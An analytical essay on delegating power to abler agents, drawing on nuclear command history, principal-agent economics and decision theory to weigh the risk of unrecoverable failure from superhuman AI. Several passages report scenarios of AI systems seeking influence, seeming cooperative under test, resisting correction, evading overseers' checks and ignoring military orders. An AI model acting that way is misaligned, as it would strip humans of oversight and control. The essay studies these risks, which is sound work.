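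One response was pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that Eisenhower approved such instructions in late 1959. Feaver and Geers report that between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch. One plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, until Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing it in 1968. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of these powers in 1976, and the public doesn't know whether any remain.

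Pre-delegation exists for situations in which the commander can't reach any political authority, so the commander must already have everything needed to issue a valid order. As Feaver and Geers point out, the officers further down would therefore have no way to tell an unauthorised order from a genuine one, and only the commander's integrity would prevent an unauthorised attack. General Curtis LeMay, who ran America's nuclear bombers, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack he would destroy them on the ground, although whether to strike first was the president's decision.

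The president is also an agent, with powers delegated by voters. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a night in an underground launch centre in Montana when the Pentagon ordered him and his crewmate to prepare to fire their missiles. He argues that the president's unchecked authority to order a launch, combined with plans to fire first or on warning of an attack, is an existential risk. Congress and the courts had several weeks to stop Nixon, but they would not have time to stop a missile launch.

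People often cite two incidents as evidence of how close the world has come to using nuclear weapons. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been out of contact with Moscow and were suffering from extreme heat. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on the submarine, helped calm him down. This account relies heavily on what Orlov remembered decades later, and the captain of another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order. The evidence is too weak to establish the popular version, in which Arkhipov cast the deciding vote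 against a launch.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket plumes. Petrov's judgement was good, but he had no power to launch anything. Russian officials later said a retaliatory strike would have required confirmation from other systems, such as ground radar. Critics of the claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war stress this point, while others reply that a report of a real attack would have reached nervous leaders at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War.

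A nuclear launch after a false alarm would be an honest mistake, not strictly a failure of delegation. It is relevant because an agent with the power to end a society can do so by mistake or by disobedience.

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how often this kind of mistake might happen. In their model, a sensor picks up a possible attack, operators check it against a second kind of sensor, and a convincing alarm reaches the country's leaders, who have minutes to decide whether to fire before the apparent attack lands. The United States had between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year from 1977 to 1983, and in most of those years none reached the second stage. The model multiplies the rate of false alarms that reach leaders by the chance that the leaders respond with a launch, separately for calm periods and crises, then adds the two results. Most of these quantities are uncertain,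 so Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

Their average estimate is a 2 percent chance of inadvertent nuclear war between the two countries each year, with a median of 0.9 percent. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.02 to 7 percent, or from about once in 5,000 years to once in 14. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the average falls to 1 percent.

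The least certain input is the chance that leaders would fire in response to an apparent attack, because none ever has. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion on which a leader explicitly considered it, in 1995, when Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket. They also had to assume that alarm rates had changed little since the early 1980s and that the Soviet system worked like the American one. The estimate is therefore a careful guess, and it is a further question whether decades without a launch are evidence of safety. But even the median would be an intolerable failure rate for a machine that could destroy a city, let alone a civilisation.

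Governments have tried to build the ordinary safeguards into their control of nuclear weapons. American launch crews work in pairs so that neither officer can fire alone, and many weapons have coded locks. These measures make it harder for one person to do irreparable harm, but they depend on the second officer being about as capable as the first, and on neither being able to bypass the locks.

### The contractor and the company account

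In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes the same point about AI with a more ordinary example. He imagines hiring a contractor called Bob. Each man wants money for himself, but this need not cause trouble. Carlsmith pays Bob for the work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law and Bob's reputation to discourage theft.

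Bob is controlled in two ways. Keeping him away from the account limits his options, which are the things he could do if he tried. The threat of prosecution changes his incentives, which determine which of those options are worth taking. How well each control works depends on Bob's abilities. If he were a better hacker, he might get into the account without anyone knowing, and the law would deter him less if he were better at avoiding detection.

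Good behaviour in ordinary conditions can be misleading. Carlsmith observes that most people will never devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People seek power less when it is hard to get, and it is usually hard to get because their abilities are close to those of their peers. An agent that could take power easily might behave differently without any change in what it wanted.

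If engineers can build AI systems that don't want to abuse what they are entrusted with, as LeCun expects, the strength of the controls on them matters much less. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously, but he thinks that where designers can't be sure of an agent's aims, the controls have to improve along with its abilities.

An agent's ability weakens exposure more directly than it weakens the other conditions, because an agent that understands its overseers can work out what they check. The effect is smaller when a check is simple and the agent can't interfere with it. Leeson would have had a harder time hiding his losses if someone in London had compared his requests for money with the clients' actual accounts, which would not have required his skill at trading.

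Outsiders are also less able to correct a superhuman AI. Carlsmith contrasts an AI system that seeks power with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. A capable agent might resist correction, as the East India Company did when it used the emperor's taxes to pay for its army. However, overseers can also become more capable, and Carlsmith suggests using other AI systems to help with security and monitoring. This works only if people have good grounds to trust those systems.

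An agent is harder to replace if everyone depends on it, and people will depend most on the most capable agents. But dependence is partly a choice, because a company can pay to keep staff who know how to do the job, or for a second system from another supplier. Skill alone also doesn't give an AI system control of resources. A system with no bank account, machinery or way to send messages starts with very little, although it may be able to persuade someone who has more. Whether agents fail separately depends more on what they have in common than on how capable each one is.

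A society can improve its rules after a failure only if survivors have the power to change them and enough time to do it. A more capable delegate need not remove either condition, as long as its failures stay small. Speed is a separate problem. The Barings inquiry was quick by official standards, but it took almost five months to explain the loss, and Leeson had run up a quarter of that loss in one day.

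## What economics says about agents abler than their principals

LeCun's professors and politicians are anecdotes, but economists have studied delegation systematically since the 1970s, including how people can get good work from an agent who knows more than they do. If abler agents were generally more dangerous, this research is one of the first places we would expect to see it. Robin Hanson argues that the research shows no such pattern. His argument is the best case for thinking that the human record carries over to AI.

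### The cost of hidden effort

Economists measure part of the cost of delegation as agency rent, the amount an agent gains beyond the pay it would need to accept the work. The agent gains this extra amount because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. An example with invented numbers shows where the rent comes from.

A shop owner hires a manager. The shop has a good month with probability 0.8 if he works hard and 0.4 if he coasts. A good month brings in £2,000 and a bad month nothing. The manager dislikes hard work enough to want an extra £100 a month for it. If the owner could watch him, she would pay the £100 only when he worked hard, and keep £1,500 a month on average (0.8 × £2,000 − £100).

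But she can't watch him. She only sees whether the month was good, so she offers a bonus B after good months. The manager works hard only if

0.8B − 100 ≥ 0.4B,

so B has to be at least £250. He then collects £200 on average for effort he would have made for £100. The other £100 is his agency rent, and the owner keeps £1,400.

The manager earns this rent even though the owner sets the terms, because she can't fine him after a bad month. If candidates could pay up front for the job, the rent would shrink or disappear. Better information would also remove it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that conflicting interests alone don't create the problem, since a principal who knows as much as the agent can in theory write a contract that makes the agent serve her anyway. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*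 (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI services and choose which model to use without the customer seeing. The problem goes away if the customer can afford an inspection that reveals the choice.

Rents can be much larger when results are a weak sign of effort. Suppose a coasting manager would have a good month 70 percent of the time. The bonus would then have to be £1,000, of which the manager would collect £800 on average. The owner would do better to offer no bonus and let him coast, which earns her £1,400. That is £100 less than she would earn with perfect supervision. Her loss is limited to £100 because she knows what coasting costs her and can always settle for it.

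### Hanson's argument

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, starts from the idea that losses from delegation plausibly grow in proportion to how much people delegate. When people do twice as much through agents, they get about twice the value, lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation, and pay about twice the rent. In the shop example, if profits and the cost of effort double, the manager's rent rises to £200, but the owner's share rises to £2,800. As AI systems become more capable, they may take more, but people will also get more.

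Hanson then notes that economists have found delegation harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, when either side is impatient or afraid of risk, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate with each other. The agent's intelligence is not among these factors. Economists typically assume that the agent is perfectly rational, which Hanson equates with being infinitely smart, and they still find limited and modest rents. Making the shop manager cleverer would therefore not change the result, since the1 models already assume he calculates flawlessly.

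Hanson also imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to run a kingdom. He finds it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average with cleverer ministers, and suspects the child would do better. He concludes that anyone who says delegation to AI will be radically different bears the burden of argument, given the size of the existing literature, for which Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers.

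Hanson's claim that smarter agents are no worse "all else equal" is a good reply to anyone who thinks a more intelligent agent automatically means more trouble for its principal. A stupid minister can also ruin a kingdom. But other things may not be equal in practice. A much cleverer agent can probably hide more, is harder to replace, and may find it easier to coordinate with others like it, and Hanson's own list includes all three. He also thought in 2019 that it was too early to work on the problem because nobody knew the details of powerful AI. That objection is weaker now that companies sell AI agents and researchers can study the contracts.

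### The scenario Hanson was attacking

Hanson was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a loss of control that doesn't begin with one powerful machine surprising its makers.

In the first half of the scenario, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime, but also by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. Machine learning lets organisations search an enormous number of strategies for improving such figures, and many of those strategies don't serve the purpose behind the figures. For a while people notice and choose better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct, while they get richer and can't agree on whether anything is wrong.

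The second half concerns AI systems that try to increase their own influence. Training rewards good performance, and a system that wants influence has reason to perform well, so training may not weed it out. Tests for cooperative behaviour could favour the systems that are best at seeming cooperative. At first these systems provide useful services and look harmless. But once society depends too much on automation to recover from a widespread breakdown, they have less reason to behave. Christiano doesn't think this requires open violence. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

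He was uncertain about much of this, including how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. One reason for hope was that engineers improve AI systems gradually, so they might build systems that do roughly the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Hanson mistakenly took Christiano to be predicting that agency rents and losses would grow until delegation left people far worse off than before. The reading was fair, because Christiano had compared the early stages to principal-agent problems in human institutions.

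### Ordinary rents and later power

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually high rents. He said it didn't, because the rents would enrich a competitor to humanity, which used to be the only superpower. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. People could likewise gain from AI for years while their share of influence over the future shrank, and then lose badly in a conflict.

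The shop manager's agency rent is £100 a month, so after thirty years he has collected £36,000. The owner was never foolish to employ him. If he then uses the money to drive her out of business, economists would not count her ruin as agency rent, because it happened outside the job. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who uses his earnings to buy a gun and shoot the principal. The East India Company followed a roughly similar path in Bengal, from trading privileges to an army. Research on rents can help show how much an agent accumulates, but not what the agent will do with it.

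The size of the rents still matters. Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems would not become rich just by being productive, since most of what they earn would go to their owners, as most of what slaves earned did. If rents are close to zero, AI systems mostly could not gain power through what they earn. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if AI makes tasks more complex and harder to monitor, but to fall if owners can easily copy a system and make the copies compete. It is also unclear how an AI system would save. Many are switched off after each task, and their rents might be computing time or influence over people, which are harder to count than money.

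Researcher Ben Garfinkel raised a different objection to the first half of Christiano's scenario. Since the Industrial Revolution, societies have relied increasingly on measurable targets and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. This is evidence against the idea that bad measures must eventually ruin everything, although people in that period could still understand what had gone wrong and change the targets.

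### What the models leave out

Carlier and Davidson also considered an older scenario, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a system suddenly becomes very capable and pursues its goal by catastrophic means that its designers hadn't foreseen. The harm occurs while the system is doing its assigned task, so it would count as an enormous agency loss. But nearly all economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out this scenario.

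Suppose the shop manager discovers something the owner never thought of, that he can sell goods on credit to people who will never pay. This makes every month look good and takes no effort. He now gets the £250 bonus every month, whereas hard work would leave him only £100 better off on average, so the contract gives him an incentive to do it. If the unpaid bills eventually come to £50,000, the owner loses that much. She can no longer count on doing at least as well as if he coasted, because that guarantee required her to know all his options.

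But the example doesn't show that such losses are likely. The £50,000 is an assumption, and £50 would have worked too. Daniel Garrett, a microeconomist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, suggested that economists neglect this kind of ignorance because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the set-up. He warned against concluding from the literature that such perverse incentives cannot occur. LeCun has said that simple terms in an AI system's objective would easily prevent harmful actions. If someone built a superintelligent system on his plan, no model of delegation could show whether the objective lacked a necessary term.

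The principals of Hanson's perfectly rational agents are usually perfectly rational too. After searching the literature and asking several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. They did not describe how they searched, as one commenter complained, so they may have missed others. Hanson has said that such models exist and don't show huge added rents, but so few models are thin evidence. Economists do study the opposite case, in which a sophisticated company is the principal and exploits a less sophisticated individual's mistakes. That suggests a gap in ability can matter, although customers can usually recover from being overcharged.

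The gap has not closed since. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), which presents its subject as increasingly relevant to cooperation between people and AI, studies principals and agents who have different ideas about how the world works. It still assumes that the principal's idea is correct and the agent's is wrong. That is sensible for many present uses, but worries about superhuman AI concern the reverse case.

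Carlier and Davidson add that results in this field depend heavily on the details. They quote an admission in a standard textbook on contracts that there are very few general results about the best contract. It is therefore risky to infer from modest rents in familiar settings that rents will be modest everywhere.

### Who enforces the contract?

The shop example assumes that the manager can't keep the £2,000. Most economic models likewise assume that a court will enforce the contract. Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, argues that Hanson's reassurance depends entirely on such enforcement, or on rivals who would keep the agent in check.

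Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied to the child monarch example with real cases. In 1483 Edward V of England, who was also twelve, lost his throne and probably his life to his "protector", Richard III. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Economists rarely encounter such cases because they mostly study places where courts work, whereas a regent may be more powerful than any court.

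These examples show that a powerful agent can destroy a principal, but not that cleverer agents do so more often. As a commenter pointed out, Armstrong had selected cases that ended badly for the monarch. A fairer test would compare how often child and adult rulers were deposed. Similar rates would be some evidence that a wide gap in understanding doesn't matter much. Another commenter made a more important criticism, which was that Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous on average, while Christiano was worried about the chance that at least one powerful system would be. If ministers were cleverer, most child monarchs could end up richer, while the few ministers who tried to usurp the throne could be more likely to succeed.

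Carlier and Davidson accept that nobody could enforce a contract against an AI stronger than the police and the army. They think enforcement is plausible while AI systems are about as smart as people, or if people can use other powerful AI systems to enforce contracts. They also suggest that if contracts were unenforceable, people would soon notice and stop using AI. That is too optimistic, because it would happen only if the first violations were visible and survivable and people were willing to give up a profitable technology over them.

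Another commenter doubted that legal contracts are the right comparison, because people will mostly delegate to an AI by shaping its aims, much as they now delegate to a computer by writing software. If they succeed, no court has to enforce the "contract", because the system already aims to keep it. This would answer Armstrong, but the whole problem then becomes whether the developers gave the system the aims they intended.

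Researchers still don't agree on how far the economics of human agents applies to AI. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) sides with Hanson on method and argues that economists already have definitions for secret disobedience by AI agents, and concrete ways to reduce it. Kolt (2026) also uses the theory to diagnose problems, but warns that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. These positions are compatible, since a theory can identify a problem correctly without providing a remedy that works.

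### What survives of Hanson's case

Hanson replied in the comments on Carlier and Davidson's article that he had never called the literature strong evidence against very high rents. He had said only that those who expect AI to be radically different should explain why. He also dismissed the complaints that economic models are limited and sensitive to their assumptions, because one could say this about any theory in any field.

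His most interesting reply was about ignorance. Real principals often don't know what their agents could do, and economists build their models to explain real delegation. If this ignorance caused a large share of real failures, economists would have an incentive to model it. He concluded that either people's ignorance about AI would differ in kind or scale from ordinary ignorance, or models of ignorance would be a useful contribution and somebody should produce them. He placed a "mild burden of proof" on his critics to do so.

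Carlier and Davidson agreed that the Bostrom and Yudkowsky scenario involves far greater ignorance than any ordinary human case, and that this counts somewhat against it. But they noted that such ignorance would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

Hanson is right that human delegation already includes ignorance. Barings' managers did not know what Leeson was doing with account 88888, and most principals are ignorant of their agents' work to a lesser degree. He is also right that nobody has shown that losses from delegation must grow faster than its benefits as agents become cleverer. Economics supports the expectation that ordinary AI services will cheat their users a little, as human services do.

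But this research can't strongly reassure us about unrecoverable failure. The damage at Barings was limited largely because institutions outside the bank were stronger than Leeson. Economists usually build such limits into their models by listing the agent's options and assuming there is a court. If a model then shows modest losses, that isn't evidence that the limits would hold for an agent able to escape them. Hanson's argument is about how often agents fail and what they cost on average, not about P(U | F), the chance that a failure is beyond repair.

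### Delegating one decision or every decision

Hanson's critics asked for models that fit AI better, and at least one model now drops some of the older assumptions. Economists studying delegation had generally assumed that the principal knew how far the agent's interests differed from her own. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lets her be uncertain about both the agent's values and its competence.

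In this framework, whether to delegate depends on three properties of the agent. Accuracy is how close its beliefs are to the truth. Value alignment is how closely its aims match the principal's. Reach is the range of things it can do, and therefore of decisions it will face. People already trade these off when they resent a financial adviser's fees but still use the adviser, who knows more about investments than they do.

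Their simplest example is about accuracy alone. The world is in one of two states, a or b, and the principal thinks them equally likely. She must choose between option 1, which gains her 1 in state a and loses her 1 in state b, and option 2, which does the opposite. On her own, she has an expected gain of zero from either. The agent shares her interests and has better information about the state, but is never certain of it.

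| True state | Agent's probability for a | Agent's expected payoff from option 1 | Agent's expected payoff from option 2 | Agent's choice | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | Option 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.8 | Option 2 | 1 |

The agent picks the right option in both states, so the principal is certain to gain 1 by delegating. If they share values and these are the only two states, she should let the agent make any decision, because its beliefs are closer to the truth than hers in both states.

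Suppose a supplier in this example secretly pays the agent a commission for choosing option 1. In state b, the agent expects −0.8 plus the commission from option 1 and 0.8 from option 2, so it still chooses correctly as long as the commission is below 1.6. The agent is misaligned, but the principal does just as well as before. With a larger commission, the agent always chooses option 1 and she gains nothing on average, which is no worse than choosing for herself. An agent that wanted her to lose would use its accuracy to make her lose 1 every time.

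Herrmann and colleagues show that delegating a particular kind of decision can be rational even when the agent is considerably misaligned, provided the agent's knowledge helps the principal more than its disloyalty hurts. This result helps LeCun's case.

Being willing to delegate every decision is much harder to justify, because it requires near-perfect alignment of both values and beliefs. Their main theorem is that a principal willing to do this would have to agree with the agent's preferences once she learned exactly what it believes and wants. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the agent must too. And whenever the agent thinks one event more likely than another, she must then think it at least as likely as the other.

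The proof constructs a decision that exposes any disagreement. Suppose some possible kind of agent would choose act B where the principal, knowing what the agent was like, would prefer A. She could then face a decision between two options that differ only if she has that kind of agent, in which case one gives her A and the other B. Delegating this decision can only hurt her, so she would not delegate every decision.

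The proof needs a very rich set of possible decisions, including artificial ones like this. It also assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and might break a tie either way. With fewer decisions, disagreement can be harmless. In another example from the paper, the principal will be offered a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. She thinks rain is 50 percent likely. The agent will say either 60 or 40 percent, but she believes it is far too cautious, and that 60 means certain rain and 40 means none. At 90p, the agent always refuses the ticket, though she would want it if she knew the agent's estimate was 60 percent. She should still delegate, because on her own she would refuse it too. At 50p, she expects the agent to buy only when it is going to rain, which earns her 25p on average.

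No one delegates every decision, so the theorem is not a direct objection to self-driving cars or automated bookkeeping. It becomes more relevant as an AI system's authority widens, because broader authority is more likely to include a decision on which the principal and the agent disagree.

### Decisions the principal never faced

An abler agent can also bring about such decisions itself. Herrmann and colleagues point out that, besides making better choices than its principal would, a more capable AI has options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation. It may also create situations that people would never have been in, such as high-stakes negotiations between machines. The principal must therefore compare the decisions she would face with the different ones the agent would face.

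An agent's wider range of options can be a reason to delegate. In one of their examples, Alice can open any of three boxes with uncertain contents, and Bob can open those and two more. They have the same beliefs and values. One of Bob's extra boxes always contains 5, and the other contains between 1 and 4. If each faces one of their available boxes at random and opens it only when that looks worthwhile, Alice gains about 0.7 on average and Bob gains 1.9. Alice would therefore benefit from delegating to Bob, even after paying him a modest fee.

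The earlier two-state example shows how reach can also do harm. Suppose the agent takes no commission and fully shares the principal's interests when choosing between options 1 and 2. But it can take a third option that she never had, which costs her 1,000 and benefits the agent by 1, and it doesn't care about that kind of cost. The better of the first two options is worth 0.6 to it in state a and 0.8 in state b, so it always takes the third. Its accuracy and its preferences between the first two options are unchanged, so its behavior when it had only those two would not have revealed its indifference to this cost.

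Perfect alignment doesn't fully solve this problem either. Herrmann and colleagues note that a principal might reasonably refuse to delegate to an agent she trusts completely if its capabilities would expose her to systematically worse situations.

To apply the framework, the principal has to estimate which decisions the agent will face and how it will handle them. She can do this for a bookkeeper or a surgeon. For a superhuman AI, she would need to assign probabilities to options she can't think of. Carlier and Davidson found that the older models leave out this same ignorance. Herrmann and colleagues have therefore clarified the problem but not removed it. They also treat both parties as ideally rational, though they reasonably argue that if broad delegation is hard to justify even then, it will be harder to justify with opaque systems.

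A principal could try to learn by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results with her own. In preliminary simulations, Herrmann and colleagues found that a standard learning method settled on the right policy, at least when the payoffs didn't vary too much. They caution that this trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

The alternative is to limit the agent's options, as Carlsmith does by keeping Bob the contractor away from the company account. The economic theory of optimal delegation is about which options a principal should leave open to an agent. But Carlier and Davidson observe that the theory assumes the agent can't get around the restriction. An effective restriction also makes a superhuman agent less useful, because much of the reason for wanting one is that it can do things people can't.

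## Unrecoverable failure and how much risk of it is tolerable

Anyone who wants the benefits of an unrestricted AI system has to accept some risk. People disagree about how much risk to accept when nobody could repair the damage, and published answers range from zero to 97 percent.

### What counts as unrecoverable

An unrecoverable failure is one after which those who lost control can never regain it, whatever they learn or do. A disaster can therefore be enormous, expensive and slow to repair and still be recoverable. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, but the population recovered after well over a century.

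In April 2002, Venezuelan officers removed President Hugo Chávez and put a businessman in his place. The failure was recoverable, since loyal troops and crowds of supporters brought Chávez back about two days later.

Portugal is a harder case. The army overthrew the republic in 1926, and the dictatorship that followed lasted until junior officers overthrew it in 1974. Portugal held free elections the next year. Many people who had voted in the 1920s died without ever voting freely again, but the country recovered. As in Bengal, whether the failure was permanent depends on whose control one means. The argument about superhuman AI concerns control by humanity as a whole.

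Human extinction is the clearest example of an unrecoverable failure, since nobody would be left to learn from it. But people could also live on, perhaps comfortably, under AI systems they could never replace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, define an existential catastrophe as extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. A comfortable life under such systems might not meet that definition, but the failure would still be unrecoverable. The best-known calculations of tolerable AI risk leave this outcome out because they count only deaths.

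An unrecoverable failure can also be hard to recognise when it happens. A Portuguese democrat in 1950 couldn't have known whether the dictatorship would end. Calling a failure unrecoverable is a prediction, and it has to rest on whether anyone still has the means to put things right.

### The bridge and the virus

Carlsmith contrasts the harm from a bridge collapse or plane crash, which is "limited, contained, and passive", with the harm from an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory. Wreckage stays in place while people clear it up, but the virus spreads, and it becomes harder to contain the longer it spreads.

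If the number of infections doubles every three days, one case becomes about a thousand in a month and a million in two. Health officials could isolate the first patient but not a million. So an escape may be recoverable in its first week but not later.

Carlsmith thinks that AI systems seeking power would be more like the virus, because they might copy themselves and become harder to stop as their power grew. Engineers made bridges, planes and rockets safe through trial and error, which involved many collapses, crashes and explosions. A virus that could kill nearly everyone leaves much less room for error. Carlsmith points out that nobody builds bridges to withstand a nuclear attack, but a store for such a virus ought to withstand one, because nuclear attacks aren't unlikely enough to ignore. He finds the human safety record at high-security laboratories, nuclear power plants and weapons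 sites far from reassuring.

The comparison applies only to an AI system that can spread and has some reason to. A misaligned system confined to one machine that its owners can switch off is more like the bridge.

### The arithmetic of ruin

Ruin is a loss that ends the series of trials, so later gains can't make up for it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, give the example of a gambler who loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game.

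Suppose every trial carries the same probability p of ruin, whatever happened in the trials before it. The probability of surviving n trials is then

(1 − p)^n.

If the risk of unrecoverable failure is 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a decade is about 90 percent. Over a century it falls to 37 percent, and over five centuries to less than 1 percent. A smaller annual risk delays failure but doesn't prevent it. At one in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is again about 37 percent.

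The outlook is much better if the risk keeps falling. The hazard rate is the probability of ruin in a given period, provided it has not yet happened. Suppose it is 1 percent in each year of the first decade, 0.5 percent in each year of the second, and so on, halving every decade. The yearly hazards add up to

10 × (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …) = 20%,

and the chance of surviving forever is about e^(−0.2), or 82 percent. Most of the danger comes early. A society that gets through the first fifty years has already faced 97 percent of it.

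In general, permanent survival has a positive probability only if the hazards add up to a finite sum. It is not enough for them to approach zero. If the chance of ruin is 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the chance of surviving n years is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … = 1/(n + 1),

which shrinks to nothing. If the yearly chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they fall fast enough to have a finite sum, and the chance of survival never drops below one half.

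If developers keep building more powerful AI systems, and each could cause an unrecoverable failure, they have to get the first one right and also make the risk fall quickly from one system to the next.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same condition to argue against stopping technological progress. A society that freezes its technology also freezes its hazard rate, and if that rate is above zero, catastrophe is certain in the end. They imagine resetting the world to 1924 over and over, repeating the nuclear standoffs of the last century until one went wrong. If more advanced technology eventually makes the world safe, moving faster through the dangerous period lowers the total risk. In a revision of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may well be high.

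This result is a problem for anyone who wants to ban superhuman AI forever to avoid ruin, because a ban would leave the other hazards in place. But it rests on the assumption that the danger comes from living at a certain level of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger that comes from developing each new technology, like an experiment that might go wrong. In that case, stagnation can lower the total risk by avoiding later experiments, and hurrying may only bring the same risks forward. Building the first superhuman AI looks more like such an experiment.

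Yampolskiy claims that every security system eventually fails, but it matters how long that takes. The same is true of extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Even at that rate, humanity could expect to last 870,000 years.

### Why expected loss misleads

Companies can sensibly judge fraud by its expected loss, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability. This works because the losses mostly happen separately and the rest of the business can pay for them.

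Suppose each shop in a chain of a hundred has its own manager, who has a 1 percent chance each year of bankrupting that shop. The chain loses about one shop a year and replaces it using profits from the others. If a single finance director instead has a 1 percent chance each year of bankrupting all hundred shops, the expected loss in the first year is still one shop. But after a century, the chain with separate managers is almost certainly still trading, while the chain with the finance director has a 63 percent chance of having gone bankrupt.

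An accountant could improve the calculation by including the profits that a bankrupt chain would have gone on to earn, which are a reasonable sum of money. Doing the same for humanity would mean putting a value on every future generation, and the answer would depend heavily on how one valued them.

### The value of keeping options open

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also leaves out the value of waiting before making an irreversible decision with uncertain consequences. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), while studying whether to develop wild land, and Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year.

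OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that can be preserved or cleared for farming. In a version with simpler numbers, clearing it now brings in 60 this period and 60 the next, or 120 in total. An intact forest is worth 20 this period. Next period it is equally likely to be worth 150, perhaps because it contains valuable genetic material, or 10, for an average of 80. Preserving the forest for good is therefore worth 100 on average, so the usual comparison favours clearing it.

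But the owner could also wait a period, find out what the forest is worth, and then decide. If it is worth 150, the owner keeps it. If it is worth 10, the owner clears it and earns 60 from farming. Waiting is therefore worth

20 + ½ × 150 + ½ × 60 = 125,

which is better than clearing it now. This isn't timidity, since 125 is itself an average and the owner needs no dislike of risk to prefer it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of analysts, himself included, had simply replaced uncertain future benefits with their expected value. That method ignores the chance to choose again with better information.

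Giving an AI system power that nobody could take back would be like clearing the forest. There is a good case for first giving it limited powers that people can withdraw, and seeing what happens. However, the OECD stresses that waiting has this value only if the decision-maker learns something from it. If people could learn how an AI system behaves with irrevocable power only by giving it that power, they would not find out by waiting, although they could still learn from other evidence.

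Delay can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD's example of climate policy, waiting for better science avoids spending that governments could never recover, but allows more warming that they could never undo. People who might have benefited from AI medicine will die while others wait for more evidence. Option value is therefore a reason to avoid irrevocable commitments where possible, but it doesn't determine how long to wait. It may not be large either. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

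### The case for accepting no risk at all

Taleb and colleagues reject cost-benefit analysis for actions that could cause irreversible ruin on a global scale. They would forbid such an action unless its proponents could show with near-certainty that it was safe. They accept ordinary risk management for local harm. They would mostly allow nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is comparatively limited, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops.

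One argument for tolerating no risk of unrecoverable failure measures harm by how much destruction there is and how long it lasts, so permanent destruction counts as an infinite loss. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, is still infinite, so on this view no finite benefit can justify the risk. By the same argument, waiting for evidence is no use, because the evidence would be the catastrophe itself.

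They also point out that someone who accepts a one in 10,000 chance of ruin as a reasonable one-off will have the same reason to accept the next one, and the one after that. This is a good warning for companies that release a new AI system every few months.

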